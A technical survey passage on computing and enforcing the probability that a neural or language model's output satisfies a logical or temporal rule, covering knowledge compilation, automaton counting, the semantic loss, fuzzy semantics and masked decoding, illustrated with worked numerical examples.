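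*NeSyA* (Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt, 2024) gives a driving example: if the driver is tired or the road is blocked, the driver must not be going fast at the next step. One transition has the condition ¬fast ∧ (blocked ∨ tired). Given an image, a neural network assigns probability 0.8 to "tired", 0.3 to "blocked" and 0.6 to "fast". If the atoms are independent, how probable is the condition?

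The direct method lists every assignment of true and false to the atoms, keeps those that satisfy the condition, multiplies the probabilities within each, and adds up the products. This is weighted model counting. Three assignments qualify here, all with "fast" false:

- Tired but not blocked: 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.224
- Blocked but not tired: 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024
- Both: 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.096

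The total is 0.344. With twenty atoms the list has about a million entries, and no known method avoids exponential time for all formulas.

For the condition as written, replacing each AND with multiplication and each OR with addition gives 0.4 × (0.3 + 0.8) = 0.44. This is too high because it counts the case "tired and blocked" twice. The equivalent condition ¬fast ∧ (tired ∨ (¬tired ∧ blocked)) counts that case only once, so the same replacement gives the correct value, 0.4 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.344.

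The rewritten condition has two properties that make the shortcut valid:

- **Decomposable:** the inputs of each AND gate have no atoms in common. They are therefore independent, and their probabilities multiply.
- **Deterministic:** the inputs of each OR gate can never be true together, so their probabilities add.

A circuit that has both properties and applies negation only to single atoms is a d-DNNF (deterministic decomposable negation normal form). Computing its probability takes one pass from the inputs to the output with one small calculation per connection, so the time is linear in the size of the circuit. If several gates use the same subcircuit, the pass evaluates it only once.

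Knowledge compilation is the conversion of a formula into such a form. The compiled circuit can be exponentially larger than the formula, so the problem remains difficult. But a program needs to compile a rule only once and can then evaluate the circuit for any number of sets of probabilities. Each evaluation consists of additions, subtractions and multiplications, so a training procedure can differentiate it. The semantic loss uses such circuits in this way.

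Binary decision diagrams are another compiled form. Each node tests one atom and leads to one of two further nodes, until the path ends at "true" or "false". In an ordered diagram, every path tests atoms in the same order, each at most once. *A Circus of Circuits* (Amarilli, Arenas and colleagues, 2024) describes how to convert such a diagram into a circuit in linear time. A node that tests atom x becomes (x ∧ g₁) ∨ (¬x ∧ g₀), where g₁ and g₀ are the circuits for its two successors. The OR gate is deterministic because x cannot be both true and false, and the AND gates are decomposable because no later node on the path tests x.

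### Unrolling Rule A into a circuit

The same survey shows how to turn an automaton into a diagram for traces of a fixed length n. The construction copies every state once for each position and connects each copy to the copies at the next position. This takes time proportional to the size of the automaton times n. For a DFA, the result is an ordered decision diagram, and therefore also a d-DNNF.

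For Rule A, let Uᵢ be the node for the state "not yet authenticated" with i events still to come. An authentication makes every continuation acceptable, a read makes none acceptable, and any other event leaves the state as it was:

Uᵢ = (the event is a) ∨ (the event is o, c or n ∧ Uᵢ₋₁)

U₀ is "true" because a session without any read satisfies the rule. The OR gate is deterministic because only one event happens at each position. The AND gate is decomposable because it joins a condition on the current event to a circuit about later events.

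Suppose that at every position, independently of the others, the probability of an authentication is 0.2, that of a read 0.3, and that of any other event 0.5. The probability of compliance is then 0.2 + 0.5 × the value for one event fewer. The number of permitted traces follows in the same way, except that an authentication contributes 5ⁱ⁻¹ traces, one for each possible continuation:

| Events to come | Permitted traces | All traces | Probability of compliance |
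|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 17 | 25 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 76 | 125 | 0.475 |

For sessions of 1,000 events, the unrolled automaton has about 3,000 nodes, while the number of possible sessions is about 10⁶⁹⁹.

The calculation requires the positions to be independent. *On the Complexity of Language Membership for Probabilistic Words* (Amarilli, Monet and colleagues, 2025) studies this setting, in which each position has its own fixed distribution over letters. A language model does not fit it, because the probability of a read at the third position depends on the first two events. Two sessions can be in the same automaton state with the same number of events left and still have different chances of compliance, so one number per node is not enough.

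### Compiling only the conditions

A circuit for a whole trace repeats the transition conditions at every position, and each trace length needs its own circuit. NeSyA, by Manginas and colleagues, avoids both problems by compiling only the transition conditions into circuits and using the automaton to track the order of events.

The automaton in the driving example has three states: no restriction (the initial state), restricted (the driver must not be fast at the next step) and violated. After the first image, the program evaluates the circuit of every transition and puts the results in a matrix T₁. The rows are the current states and the columns the next states:

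| | No restriction | Restricted | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No restriction** | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0 |
| **Restricted** | 0.056 | 0.344 | 0.6 |
| **Violated** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The entry 0.344 is the probability computed above. The automaton is deterministic, so exactly one transition from each state applies, and each row therefore adds up to one.

The program also keeps a vector with the probability of being in each state, which starts as (1, 0, 0). Multiplying it by T₁ gives (0.14, 0.86, 0). For the second image, the network assigns 0.7 to "tired", 0.9 to "blocked" and 0.3 to "fast". Multiplying the vector by the matrix built from these values gives about (0.022, 0.720, 0.258). The first two states are accepting, so the two-image sequence satisfies the rule with probability 0.742.

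Manginas and colleagues prove that the result is exactly the sum of the probabilities of all traces the automaton accepts. Once the conditions are compiled, each step takes time polynomial in the sizes of the circuits and the number of states, and graphics processors handle the matrix multiplications well. In their tests, the method was orders of magnitude faster than DeepStochLog, a system that derives sequences from a grammar. Like the unrolled circuit, the method treats the steps as independent once the network has assigned its probabilities. This assumption is reasonable for a series of images but not for text that a model generates token by token.

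### Counting the strings an automaton accepts

Counting the strings of length n that an automaton accepts is the simplest case of weighing continuations, with every string given the same weight. This is easy for a DFA because each string follows exactly one path. The program counts the accepting paths one layer at a time, as in the table for Rule A.

An NFA can have several accepting paths for the same string. Take the rule that at least one of the keywords "hair" and "iron" occurs exactly once, and consider two-word texts made of "hair", "iron" and "the". Each keyword's branch of the NFA accepts four texts, but both branches accept "hair iron" and "iron hair", so the eight accepting paths correspond to only six different texts. In larger automata, a string can have exponentially many accepting paths. Counting exactly how many strings of a given length an NFA accepts is #P-complete, meaning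 it is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of an arbitrary logical formula.

The difficulty comes from strings that have many accepting paths. Amarilli, Monet and colleagues prove that exact weighing takes polynomial time when no string has more than a fixed number of them. The NFA for "the k-th token from the end is a keyword" has only one accepting path for each string it accepts, because only one token is k-th from the end. A program can therefore count these strings exactly without building the DFA of 2ᵏ states.

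For other NFAs, a program can approximate the count. The goal is a fully polynomial randomised approximation scheme (FPRAS). The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm returns an estimate within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ. Its running time must be polynomial in the size of the problem, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

Arenas, Croquevielle, Jayaram and Riveros gave the first FPRAS for counting the strings of a given length that an NFA accepts in *#NFA admits an FPRAS* (2019). Its running time grows as n¹⁷m¹⁷/ε¹⁴ for m states, strings of length n and a tolerance of ε. *Towards practical FPRAS for #NFA* (Meel and de Colnet, 2025) reduced this to roughly n²m³/ε². For 100 states, strings of length 100 and a tolerance of 10 per cent, the number of steps falls from 10⁸² to 10¹², ignoring constants and logarithms.

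Both algorithms work through the unrolled NFA layer by layer. For every state, they keep an estimate of how many strings lead there and a small random sample of those strings. Meel and de Colnet extend the samples from one layer by one letter to get the samples for the next. To avoid counting a string twice, they put the states in a fixed order and keep a string only if it arrived through the earliest state that could have produced it. They then divide the sample size by the sampling rate to get the new estimate. Earlier algorithms drew fresh samples at every state to keep them independent, which was very slow. Meel and de Colnet reuse samples and prove that the estimate remains accurate even though the samples are dependent.

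Heissl, Huynh and colleagues turned this algorithm into a practical program in *FastNFA*. Within a limit of 300 seconds, the program solved more than ten times as many benchmarks as a direct implementation. They also ran the original algorithm on 298 random automata with a permitted error of 80 per cent, and its largest actual error was about 6 per cent. In *Approximate Counting for Symbolic Automata*, Meel, Mathur and de Colnet (2026) extended the method to automata with conditions on their transitions. Their algorithm only needs to test whether an event satisfies a condition, estimate how many events do, and draw one of them at random, so it never lists them all. Sun and Meel's text generator uses a weighted version of this method.

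Some rules cannot be expressed by any finite automaton. If every open needs its own close and sessions can be of any length, the number of open cases has no upper limit, so the automaton would need infinitely many states. A context-free grammar, the kind that defines most programming languages, can express this rule. Exact counting takes polynomial time when the grammar gives each string only one derivation, as a grammar for this rule can. For ambiguous grammars, exact counting is #P-complete. *#CFG and #DNNF admit FPRAS* (Meel and de Colnet, 2024; final version 2026) gave the first FPRAS for all context-free grammars, which also covers circuits that are decomposable but not deterministic. Sun and Meel put its running time at g¹⁴n⁵⁷/ε⁴ for a grammar of size g, again leaving out the factor for δ. Even with g and n both equal to 10 and a tolerance of 10 per cent, that comes to 10⁷⁵ steps.

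## The semantic loss: training a model to satisfy a rule

If a program can compute and differentiate the probability that a network's output satisfies a rule, it can also train the network to raise that probability. Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced a training penalty that does this, called the semantic loss, in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2018).

### From a probability to a loss

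Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce a number called the loss. Let p(y) be the probability that the network gives to an output y, and let φ be the rule. The probability of satisfying the rule is a sum over all outputs that satisfy it, and the semantic loss is minus its natural logarithm:

P(φ) = Σ p(y), over all y that satisfy φ

L(φ) = −log P(φ)

The loss is zero if the network gives all its probability to permitted outputs, and it grows without limit as P(φ) approaches zero.

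The logarithm follows from requiring that the penalties for independent rules add. If two rules concern unrelated parts of the output, and the network satisfies them independently with probabilities P₁ and P₂, it satisfies both with probability P₁ × P₂. The only decreasing functions that turn such products into sums are positive multiples of −log. Maximum likelihood, the usual principle behind training, leads to the same formula if we treat "the output satisfies the rule" as an observed fact and choose the parameters that make it most probable.

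The loss depends only on which outputs satisfy the rule, so equivalent formulas always have the same loss. It can be computed without correct answers. Developers normally add it to an ordinary training loss, because a model can satisfy the rule without learning its task. For example, a model that never reads a record satisfies Rule A perfectly.

### Rule A over two events

Suppose a network predicts a session of two events. For each event, independently of the other, it gives probability 0.5 to a (authenticate), 0.3 to r (read) and 0.2 to n (anything else). The program starts with all the probability in the initial state of Rule A's DFA and moves it along the transitions:

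| | Not yet authenticated | Authenticated | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first event | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| After the second event | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

At the second event, only the 0.2 probability in "not yet authenticated" can still move to another state. Of this, 0.1 moves to "authenticated", 0.06 moves to "violated" and 0.04 stays. The two accepting states then hold a total probability of 0.64, so the loss is −log 0.64, or about 0.446.

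Training changes these probabilities through the logits, the raw scores that the softmax function converts into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to an option's logit is the option's current probability minus its probability given that the session complies. Given compliance, the first event is *a* with probability 0.5/0.64 = 0.78 and *r* with probability zero. Training therefore raises the logit of *a* in proportion to 0.28 and lowers that of *r* in proportion to 0.3. A read is legal as the second event if an authentication came first, so it still has probability 0.23 given compliance, and training lowers its logit in proportion to only 0.07. One step of gradient descent with step size one raises the probability of compliance from 0.64 to 0.74.

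Later steps achieve less because the derivative shrinks along with the violation rate. In the simplest case, a single event with one permitted and one forbidden option, plain gradient descent reduces the violation rate roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps. Reaching one violation in a million therefore takes about a thousand times as many steps as reaching one in a thousand.

### From independent outputs to language models

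*A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2023) gives two reasons why P(φ) can be hard to compute. The rule may have exponentially many solutions, although a compact d-DNNF circuit often solves this problem. The model's distribution can also make the computation hard.

In the example, the program could treat the 0.2 probability in "not yet authenticated" as a single quantity because the second event did not depend on the first. In an autoregressive model, sessions in the same automaton state can have different chances of compliance, so the program has to track each history separately. By the last event of a 20-event session, there are 3¹⁹ histories, more than a billion, in which Rule A is still undecided. Ahmed and colleagues note that, for autoregressive models in general, even the probability of a single variable, such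 as whether the tenth token is a given word, is #P-hard to compute.

Keeping the outputs independent would avoid this problem, but Emile van Krieken and colleagues argued in 2024 that the independence assumption causes another. A network with independent outputs cannot express uncertainty between several permitted answers, so the semantic loss pushes it towards unjustified confidence. Suppose half of all real sessions are a, r and the other half are n, n. An independent model that matches the frequency of each event also produces n, r, a violation, in a quarter of sessions, which gives it a loss of 0.288. To bring the loss to zero, the model must either never begin with n or never continue with r, and either way it can no longer produce one of the two real sessions.

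One reply is that the objection matters less when each input has a single correct answer, as a Sudoku puzzle does, because the finished network should then be certain. Another is to use an autoregressive model, which can give r probability one after a and zero after n. Ahmed and colleagues found a large benefit from this change alone. They trained networks to find the path with the lowest total weight across a 12 × 12 map from the video game Warcraft II, given only an image of the terrain. A network with independent outputs produced a valid path on 56.9 per cent of test maps, and on 61.2 per cent after training with the semantic loss. An autoregressive network reached 76.6 per cent without the semantic loss.

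### Independence around a single sample

Ahmed and colleagues' pseudo-semantic loss keeps the autoregressive model and assumes independence only in the neighbourhood of one of its outputs. It takes four steps:

1. Draw a complete output y from the model.
2. At each position in turn, substitute every possible token, leave the rest of y unchanged, and let the model score the resulting sequences.
3. Rescale the scores at each position so that they add up to one. This gives the probability of each token there, given all the other tokens of y, including the later ones.
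4. Treat the positions as independent with these probabilities, and compute the probability of the rule with a circuit.

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. The definition averages it over samples, but the algorithm computes it from one sample. The second step takes a lot of compute, since a text of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 would require scoring a million sequences.

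Changing the probabilities of the second event in the two-event example shows the size of the error. The first event keeps its earlier probabilities, but the probability of a read at the second is now 0.8 after a, 0.4 after r and 0.1 after n. The true probability of compliance is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.68. If the model draws the session a, r, the method first computes the probabilities of the first event given that the second is r, which are 0.74 for a, 0.22 for r and 0.04 for n. Combining these with the probabilities for the second event after a gives an estimate of 0.75, which is too high. If a and n share the remaining probability at the second event equally, the average estimate over all possible samples is 0.62, which is too low. In the example with the two real sessions, the method gives the correct value of one for both samples, so it does not penalize justified uncertainty there.

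Ahmed and colleagues measured how widely the approximation spreads its probability for GPT-2. Its entropy averaged 35 bits, against 81 bits for GPT-2 itself, so it covers a far smaller range of texts, and violations that look very different from the sampled text have little influence on the loss. Within that range, the approximation was fairly close to GPT-2, with an average divergence of 4.8 bits.

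Training with this loss raised the share of valid Warcraft paths from 76.6 to 79.0 per cent. On Sudoku puzzles with ten empty cells, the share of correct grids rose from 22.4 to 28.2 per cent. The trained networks still broke the rules on about a fifth of the maps and nearly three quarters of the puzzles.

### Sampling whole traces

We can also estimate P(φ) by sampling many traces from the model and computing the fraction that the automaton accepts. This works for any model, but it provides no derivative for training, because the automaton only accepts or rejects each trace and a tiny change in the parameters usually doesn't change the sampled traces.

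*Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring* (Mezini, Umili and colleagues, 2025) replaces both the draw of an event and the verdict on the rule with smooth versions. For the draw, it uses the Gumbel-softmax method. Adding random Gumbel noise to the log-probabilities and picking the largest result draws an event with exactly the model's probabilities. The method replaces "pick the largest" with a sharp softmax, which gives nearly all the weight to one event and a little to the others. Since the noise does not depend on the model's parameters, the program can differentiate the result with respect to them.

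DeepDFA, the differentiable automaton of Umili and colleagues, computes the verdict. Like NeSyA, it multiplies the current state distribution by a transition matrix at each step. If an event is 98 per cent "close" and 2 per cent "open", it averages the two events' matrices with those weights. A trace counts as compliant only if it produces the end symbol in an accepting state, so a trace cut off by the length limit fails.

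In one of the paper's worked examples, the rule has the same form as Rule B (a close after every open), and the model draws three soft traces. The first closes its case but never ends, and the automaton accepts it with probability 0.17. The second closes its case and ends (0.8), and the third ends with the case still open (0.02). The average probability is 0.33, so the loss is 1.11.

Mezini and colleagues call this the global loss. Their local loss, which takes less computation, follows a real trace from the training data instead of generating traces. At each step, it adds up the probability of every next event after which no continuation could comply. In the session n, o, n, c, the only such event is ending the session while the case is open. If the model assigns this event probabilities of 0.15 and 0.2 at the two steps where the case is open, the average loss over five steps is 0.077. The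 local loss can be zero for a model that leaves a case open until the length limit, the same postponement that makes Rule B hard to enforce. It also trains the model only on correct beginnings, so the model isn't trained to continue from its own mistakes.

### Results in process prediction and navigation

Mezini and colleagues tested both losses on predicting the rest of a business process from roughly its first half. They used records of hospital sepsis patients, closed problem reports and travel permits. A mining program found rules that held in at least 85 per cent of the test traces, and they removed every trace that broke any of these rules. The 39 rules for the sepsis data together needed a DFA of only ten states. To simulate unreliable records, they then randomly replaced up to 40 per cent of the event labels in the training data, which left as few as 4.4 per cent of the sepsis training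 traces compliant.

The table shows the sepsis results at this highest noise level. The model was an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, and it always chose the most probable next event. The weights of the data loss and the logic loss add up to one.

| Training | Weight of the data loss | Compliant predictions | Similarity to the real continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 1 | 58.9% | 68.1% |
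| Global loss | 0.95 | 92.4% | 69.9% |
| Global loss | 0.85 | 99.3% | 73.8% |
| Global loss | 0.05 | 100% | 55.5% |
| Local loss | 0.25 | 98.8% | 72.8% |

A moderate amount of logic made the predictions more compliant and more accurate, because it helped the network ignore the noise. Too much logic made them compliant but less like the real processes. Compliance rose similarly in transformers, the architecture behind current language models, from 63.2 per cent to between 95.1 and 99.1 per cent.

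The gain in accuracy may be smaller in practice, because the rules came from the test traces and the logic losses therefore gave the networks information about the test that the baseline did not have. The 100 per cent is also a limited guarantee, since it comes from about 6,400 predictions (143 test traces, three starting points and 15 runs). If failures were independent, a model that failed once in 10,000 predictions would pass a test of that size about half the time.

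*Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, 2026) applied the global loss to agents that learn from recorded runs. The agents crossed a small grid with bombs and goals under one of two rules. The first rule forbade stepping on a bomb, and the second also required eventually reaching a goal. The results varied greatly between two transformer designs.

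The first design, the Decision Transformer, chooses actions to match a desired total reward. Without the logic loss, it hit a bomb in every test, and weighting the loss at up to 0.4 changed nothing. At 0.6 the agent avoided the bombs but never reached a goal, and at 0.8 it satisfied both rules in every test. The second design, the Trajectory Transformer, predicts states, actions and rewards as one long sequence. Its compliance with the bomb rule rose from 35.3 per cent to at most 49.9 per cent. Its compliance with the combined rule rose from 1.8 to 4.7 per cent, while the rate of bomb hits stayed at about 65 per cent.

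Ansarifard and colleagues have no explanation yet for the difference, and each figure averages only three training runs. The Decision Transformer's all-or-nothing results suggest that it takes much the same route in every test. If so, its perfect score covers very few situations.

### Fuzzy truth values

All these methods need an automaton, which can be very large. Fuzzy logic avoids it by evaluating the formula directly on degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Andreoni and colleagues compare three ways to do this. All of them define "not x" as 1 − x, but they combine degrees differently:

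- **Gödel:** "and" takes the smaller degree, "or" the larger.
- **Product:** "and" multiplies the degrees, and "or" gives x + y − xy.
- **Łukasiewicz:** "and" gives x + y − 1, but never less than 0, and "or" gives x + y, but never more than 1.

Applied to the original two-event example, with a at 0.5 and r at 0.3 in both positions, they give these values for Rule A and its two halves:

| | ¬r U a | G ¬r | Rule A |
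|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Gödel | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Product | 0.675 | 0.49 | 0.834 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1 |

Under Łukasiewicz semantics, Rule A is completely true, so a loss based on this value would be zero even though the model breaks the rule in 36 per cent of sessions. Gödel semantics comes closest here, but its result always depends on a single degree of truth at a single position, so only that one receives a training signal.

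Rewriting a formula in an equivalent form can also change its fuzzy value. In ordinary LTLf, Rule A is equivalent to ¬r W a, where W ("weak until") works like U but does not require an authentication ever to happen. Gödel semantics gives 0.7 for both versions, but product semantics gives 0.834 for the original and 0.798 for the rewritten one. Andreoni and colleagues show that only Gödel semantics preserves all the usual equivalences between temporal operators. Under the other two, weak until and a related operator called strong release must be defined separately, and "and" no longer distributes over "or". Some equivalences hold in all three, including De Morgan's laws and the definitions of F and G in terms of X and U.

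Researchers usually compare fuzzy and exact methods on a recognition task. A network is trained on image sequences labelled only by whether the whole sequence obeyed a rule, and must infer which event each image shows. Manginas and colleagues trained NeSyA, their exact method, and FuzzyA, a fuzzy automaton with Product semantics, on 200 synthetic driving sequences for each of three rules. With sequences of 30 images, NeSyA classified 100, 94 and 97 per cent of test sequences correctly on the three rules, and FuzzyA 98, 55 and 50 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. On the hardest rule, NeSyA trained in 4 minutes and FuzzyA in 87.

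FuzzyA still uses an automaton. Andreoni and colleagues instead evaluated the formula directly. Their approach matched and sometimes exceeded the accuracy of exact probabilistic methods, and it scaled much better. They also found that accuracy depended considerably on the choice of fuzzy semantics.

Umili and colleagues tested DeepDFA on the same kind of task, with 20 DECLARE rules and images of handwritten digits. They trained on sequences of up to five images and tested on sequences of 10 and 15. DeepDFA was clearly more accurate than FuzzyA and slightly more accurate than NeSyA, although the averages include only the seven of ten runs with the best training accuracy. On surveillance videos of people meeting and walking together, both exact methods had an F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the best purely neural network. With only three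 test videos, the scores varied widely between runs.

These recognition tests show that the exact probability is a good training signal, but they do not measure how often a model breaks a rule when it generates traces itself. They also show that a network can satisfy a rule for the wrong reasons. In one of Umili and colleagues' navigation tasks, an agent has to visit a pickaxe, a door and a lava cell in any order, and it must learn to recognise them from the reward alone. If the reward comes only at the end, a success indicates only that the last image showed one of the three, so the network can confuse them without increasing its loss.

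### Why a low loss is not a guarantee

With finite logits, softmax gives every sequence within the length limit a nonzero probability. If the rule forbids even one of these sequences, P(φ) is below one and the semantic loss is above zero. Training cannot change this unless the network's output layer excludes forbidden sequences. This alone shows very little, though, because the total probability of the forbidden sequences could be far too small to matter.

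A model with exact semantic loss L breaks the rule with probability 1 − e^(−L), which is almost equal to L when L is small. A loss of 0.446 means the model breaks the rule in 36 per cent of sessions, and a loss of 0.0001 means it does so in about one session in ten thousand.

Developers usually track the average loss over many inputs. If that average is L, the average violation rate on those inputs is at most 1 − e^(−L), but the violations may be concentrated on a few inputs. An average loss of 0.01 over 1,000 inputs could come from a single input with a loss of 10, on which the model breaks the rule almost every time.

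The ordinary training loss can also keep the violation rate up. Suppose that a share d of the training traces with a certain beginning continue with a forbidden event. If the data loss has weight α and the local logic loss has weight 1 − α, the total is lowest when the model gives the forbidden event probability α × d. With d = 0.3 and α = 0.75, that is 22.5 per cent. A program that always picks the most probable event will still avoid the forbidden one if some permitted event is more probable. This may partly explain the near-perfect compliance that Mezini and colleagues obtained from very noisy data. When they drew events at random, with a setting that favours probable ones, the results were often slightly worse.

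Finally, the formula 1 − e^(−L) requires the exact loss, which is impractical to compute for most autoregressive models. In the small examples above, the pseudo-semantic loss gave a compliance probability of 0.75 or 0.62 when the true value was 0.68, and one fuzzy method gave 1 when the true value was 0.64. Even an exact value applies only to the inputs it was computed for.

### Training before enforcement

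Training can still be worthwhile when another method enforces the rule afterwards. If that method is resampling, raising P(φ) from 0.01 to 0.64 reduces the average number of attempts from 100 to fewer than two.

Training with the semantic loss also reduces how much the enforcing program has to change the model's behaviour. Exact conditioning multiplies the probability of every permitted trace by 1/P(φ). The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the conditioned model from the unconditioned one, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is therefore exactly −log P(φ), which is the semantic loss.

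However, the total distortion may not shrink, because training also changes the model. A faithful enforcement method preserves the trained model's preferences among permitted traces, and those preferences can differ from the original model's. The change can be large. On the sepsis data, the heavily weighted global loss cut similarity to the real continuations from 68.1 to 55.5 per cent, and the Decision Transformer avoided every bomb by never reaching a goal.

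The closest thing to a test of training followed by enforcement is an experiment by Ahmed and colleagues on toxic language. Their rule was that GPT-2 must not produce any word from a list of slurs and swear words. They compared the original model with SGEAT, a version fine-tuned on GPT-2's own non-toxic texts, and with a version that added the pseudo-semantic loss to SGEAT. They then ran each model with and without a hard ban that set the probability of the listed words to zero. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, according to an automatic classifier:

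| Model | Without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34.11% | 27.92% |
| SGEAT | 14.05% | 10.73% |
| SGEAT with pseudo-semantic loss | 9.80% | 9.20% |

The ban lowered the rate by about six percentage points for the original model but by less than one for the model trained on the rule, which suggests that the ban intervened less often after training. This evidence is indirect because a text can be toxic without containing a listed word, and the experiment did not measure how often the ban intervened. Training also raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, from 25.85 for GPT-2 to 28.14 for the model with the pseudo-semantic loss, although SGEAT alone was slightly worse at 28.72.

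A direct test would be to train a model on a temporal rule, enforce the rule during generation, and compare the number of rejected samples and the distortion with those of a model not trained on the rule. Ansarifard and colleagues list combining their loss with constrained decoding as future work.

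## Masked decoding: removing tokens that break the rule

Masked decoding enforces a rule during generation by setting to zero the probability of every next token that would leave no permitted continuation. It needs no training and works with any model whose token probabilities a program can change before each draw. The idea of consulting a temporal formula during generation appeared early in business-process prediction. *Enhancing Deep Sequence Generation with Logical Temporal Knowledge* describes how Di Francescomarino and colleagues used such a formula to steer the search for a likely continuation.

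### The algorithm

For now, we treat each event in the running example as a single token. Before generation starts, the program builds the rule's DFA. For every state q, it also computes the distance d(q), which is the length of the shortest path from q to an accepting state. Accepting states have distance 0, and states that cannot reach one, such as "violated", have infinite distance. A single backward search from the accepting states finds all the distances.

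During generation, the program keeps track of the current state q and the number k of events still allowed. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the model to get the probability of each option.
2. For each event v, look up the next state q′, and keep v if d(q′) ≤ k − 1. Keep the end symbol only if q is accepting.
3. Set the probabilities of all other options to zero, and divide the remaining ones by their sum Z so that they add up to one.
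4. Draw an option. If it is the end symbol, stop. Otherwise move to the next state and reduce k by one.

Suppose Rules A and B both apply. The agent has opened a case, has not yet authenticated the customer, and has two events left:

| Option | Model's probability | Distance afterwards | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (authenticate) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| r (read) | 0.4 | infinite | 0 |
| o (open) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 |
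| c (close) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| n (anything else) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| end | 0.1 | not accepting | 0 |

The read would break Rule A, and ending now would break Rule B. The other four options keep their relative probabilities. If the program draws n, one event remains and only c passes the test, so c gets probability 1 even if the model assigned it a probability near zero.

### Soundness and its premises

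The proof shows that d(q) ≤ k holds at every step. It holds at the start if the limit is long enough for at least one permitted trace, and step 2 keeps only events that preserve it. At least one option always remains. If q is accepting, the end symbol is available. Otherwise, the first event on a shortest path to an accepting state leads to a state with distance d(q) − 1 ≤ k − 1, so step 2 keeps that event. When k reaches zero, d(q) must also be zero, so q is accepting and only the end symbol is left. Every run therefore ends within the limit in an accepting state, so its trace satisfies the formula.

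The method is also complete for traces within the limit, since it removes an option only when no continuation could succeed.

Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, give a shorter proof for grammars without a length limit. The end symbol is available only when the text so far is complete and valid, so any text that ends is valid. The proof does not cover texts that never end. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) accordingly describes the guarantee of current engines as covering the decoding procedure, but not termination or the meaning of the result.

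Both proofs assume that the automaton matches the rule and that the program controls the length limit, and either assumption can fail in practice. A server that cuts the text off before the program's limit can leave a case open. A limit that is too short also leads to fewer correct answers. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on school mathematics problems without a mask. With a limit of 256 tokens, 59.2 per cent of the answers hit the limit and 51.55 per cent were correct. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, 93.18 per cent were correct. A mask that reserved room for a valid ending would have made the short answers well-formed, but the model would still have had too little room to work them out.

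At least one permitted token must also have a probability above zero. In theory, a softmax gives every token a positive probability, but many programs keep only the most probable tokens before sampling. If they do this before applying the mask, the mask may remove every token that is left.

Finally, the program needs access to the model's probabilities. A user who receives only finished text over the internet cannot mask tokens, and can only reject a whole output or tool call and ask for another. Some providers offer masking themselves, but they decide which rules are available. Of the three providers tested in *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), two supported masking only for JSON, a common data format made of named fields.

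### From events to tokens

In real text, one event usually takes several tokens, and a token can cross the boundary between two of the rule's symbols. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (Koo, Liu and He, 2024) gives the example of the function call `foo(x="bar")`. A programming language divides it into names, brackets, an equals sign and a quoted string, but a language model may have a single token `x="` that covers a variable name, the equals sign and the beginning of the string. Forcing the model to use only tokens that fit the rule's symbols would avoid the problem, but it can lower the quality of the text, because the model then has to produce token sequences that were rare in its training data.

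A mask must also leave a token available unless choosing it would make breaking the rule unavoidable. Suppose an agent has two tools, read_record and read_policy, and only read_record requires authentication. Before the agent authenticates, the mask must allow the token "read", which could begin either name, and then remove "_record" as the next token.

Koo and colleagues solve both problems with a transducer, an automaton that writes output as it reads. Their transducer reads tokens and writes the characters they stand for. Connecting its output to an automaton that checks the rule on characters gives an automaton that reads tokens and accepts a sequence exactly when its text obeys the rule. The transducer depends only on the model's vocabulary, and the character automaton depends only on the rule, so a program can prepare them separately.

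One of their small examples has a vocabulary of five tokens (f, oo, foo, for and food) and requires one or more repetitions of "foo" followed by "d". The combined automaton looks like this, with a dash for a token that the mask removes whatever the length limit:

| State | f | oo | foo | for | food | Tokens to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | after f | – | after foo | – | done | 1 |
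| After f | – | after foo | – | – | – | 2 |
| After foo | after f | – | after foo | – | done | 1 |
| Done | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |

The token "food" combines the last repetition with the final letter. The text "foofood" can be split into tokens in two ways, foo + food and f + oo + food, and the automaton accepts both. The distances in the last column are measured in tokens, as is the limit. With a limit of two tokens, the program must remove f at the start, because f + oo uses both tokens before the text is complete.

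Removing only a word's usual token is not a sound way to ban the word, because the model can still assemble it from smaller tokens. Different vocabulary entries can also stand for identical text (*GRID*, 2026), so a mask has to cover every entry with that spelling. Completeness is a smaller problem. If the rule permits hexadecimal numbers but the vocabulary can spell only the digits 0 to 9, the method cannot produce numbers that contain the letters A to F.

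Koo and colleagues tested their masks on two small Gemma models, which had to answer science questions in a prescribed format. The masks raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 9 to 100 per cent for the smaller model and from 65 to 100 per cent for the larger one.

### The cost of a mask

A naive mask builder rechecks the whole text for each of perhaps 100,000 candidate tokens at every step. With a token-level DFA, generation only requires following a table. Koo and colleagues' implementation took a few microseconds per step, and it compiled a JSON format in a few milliseconds, compared with tens of seconds for the earlier tool Outlines.

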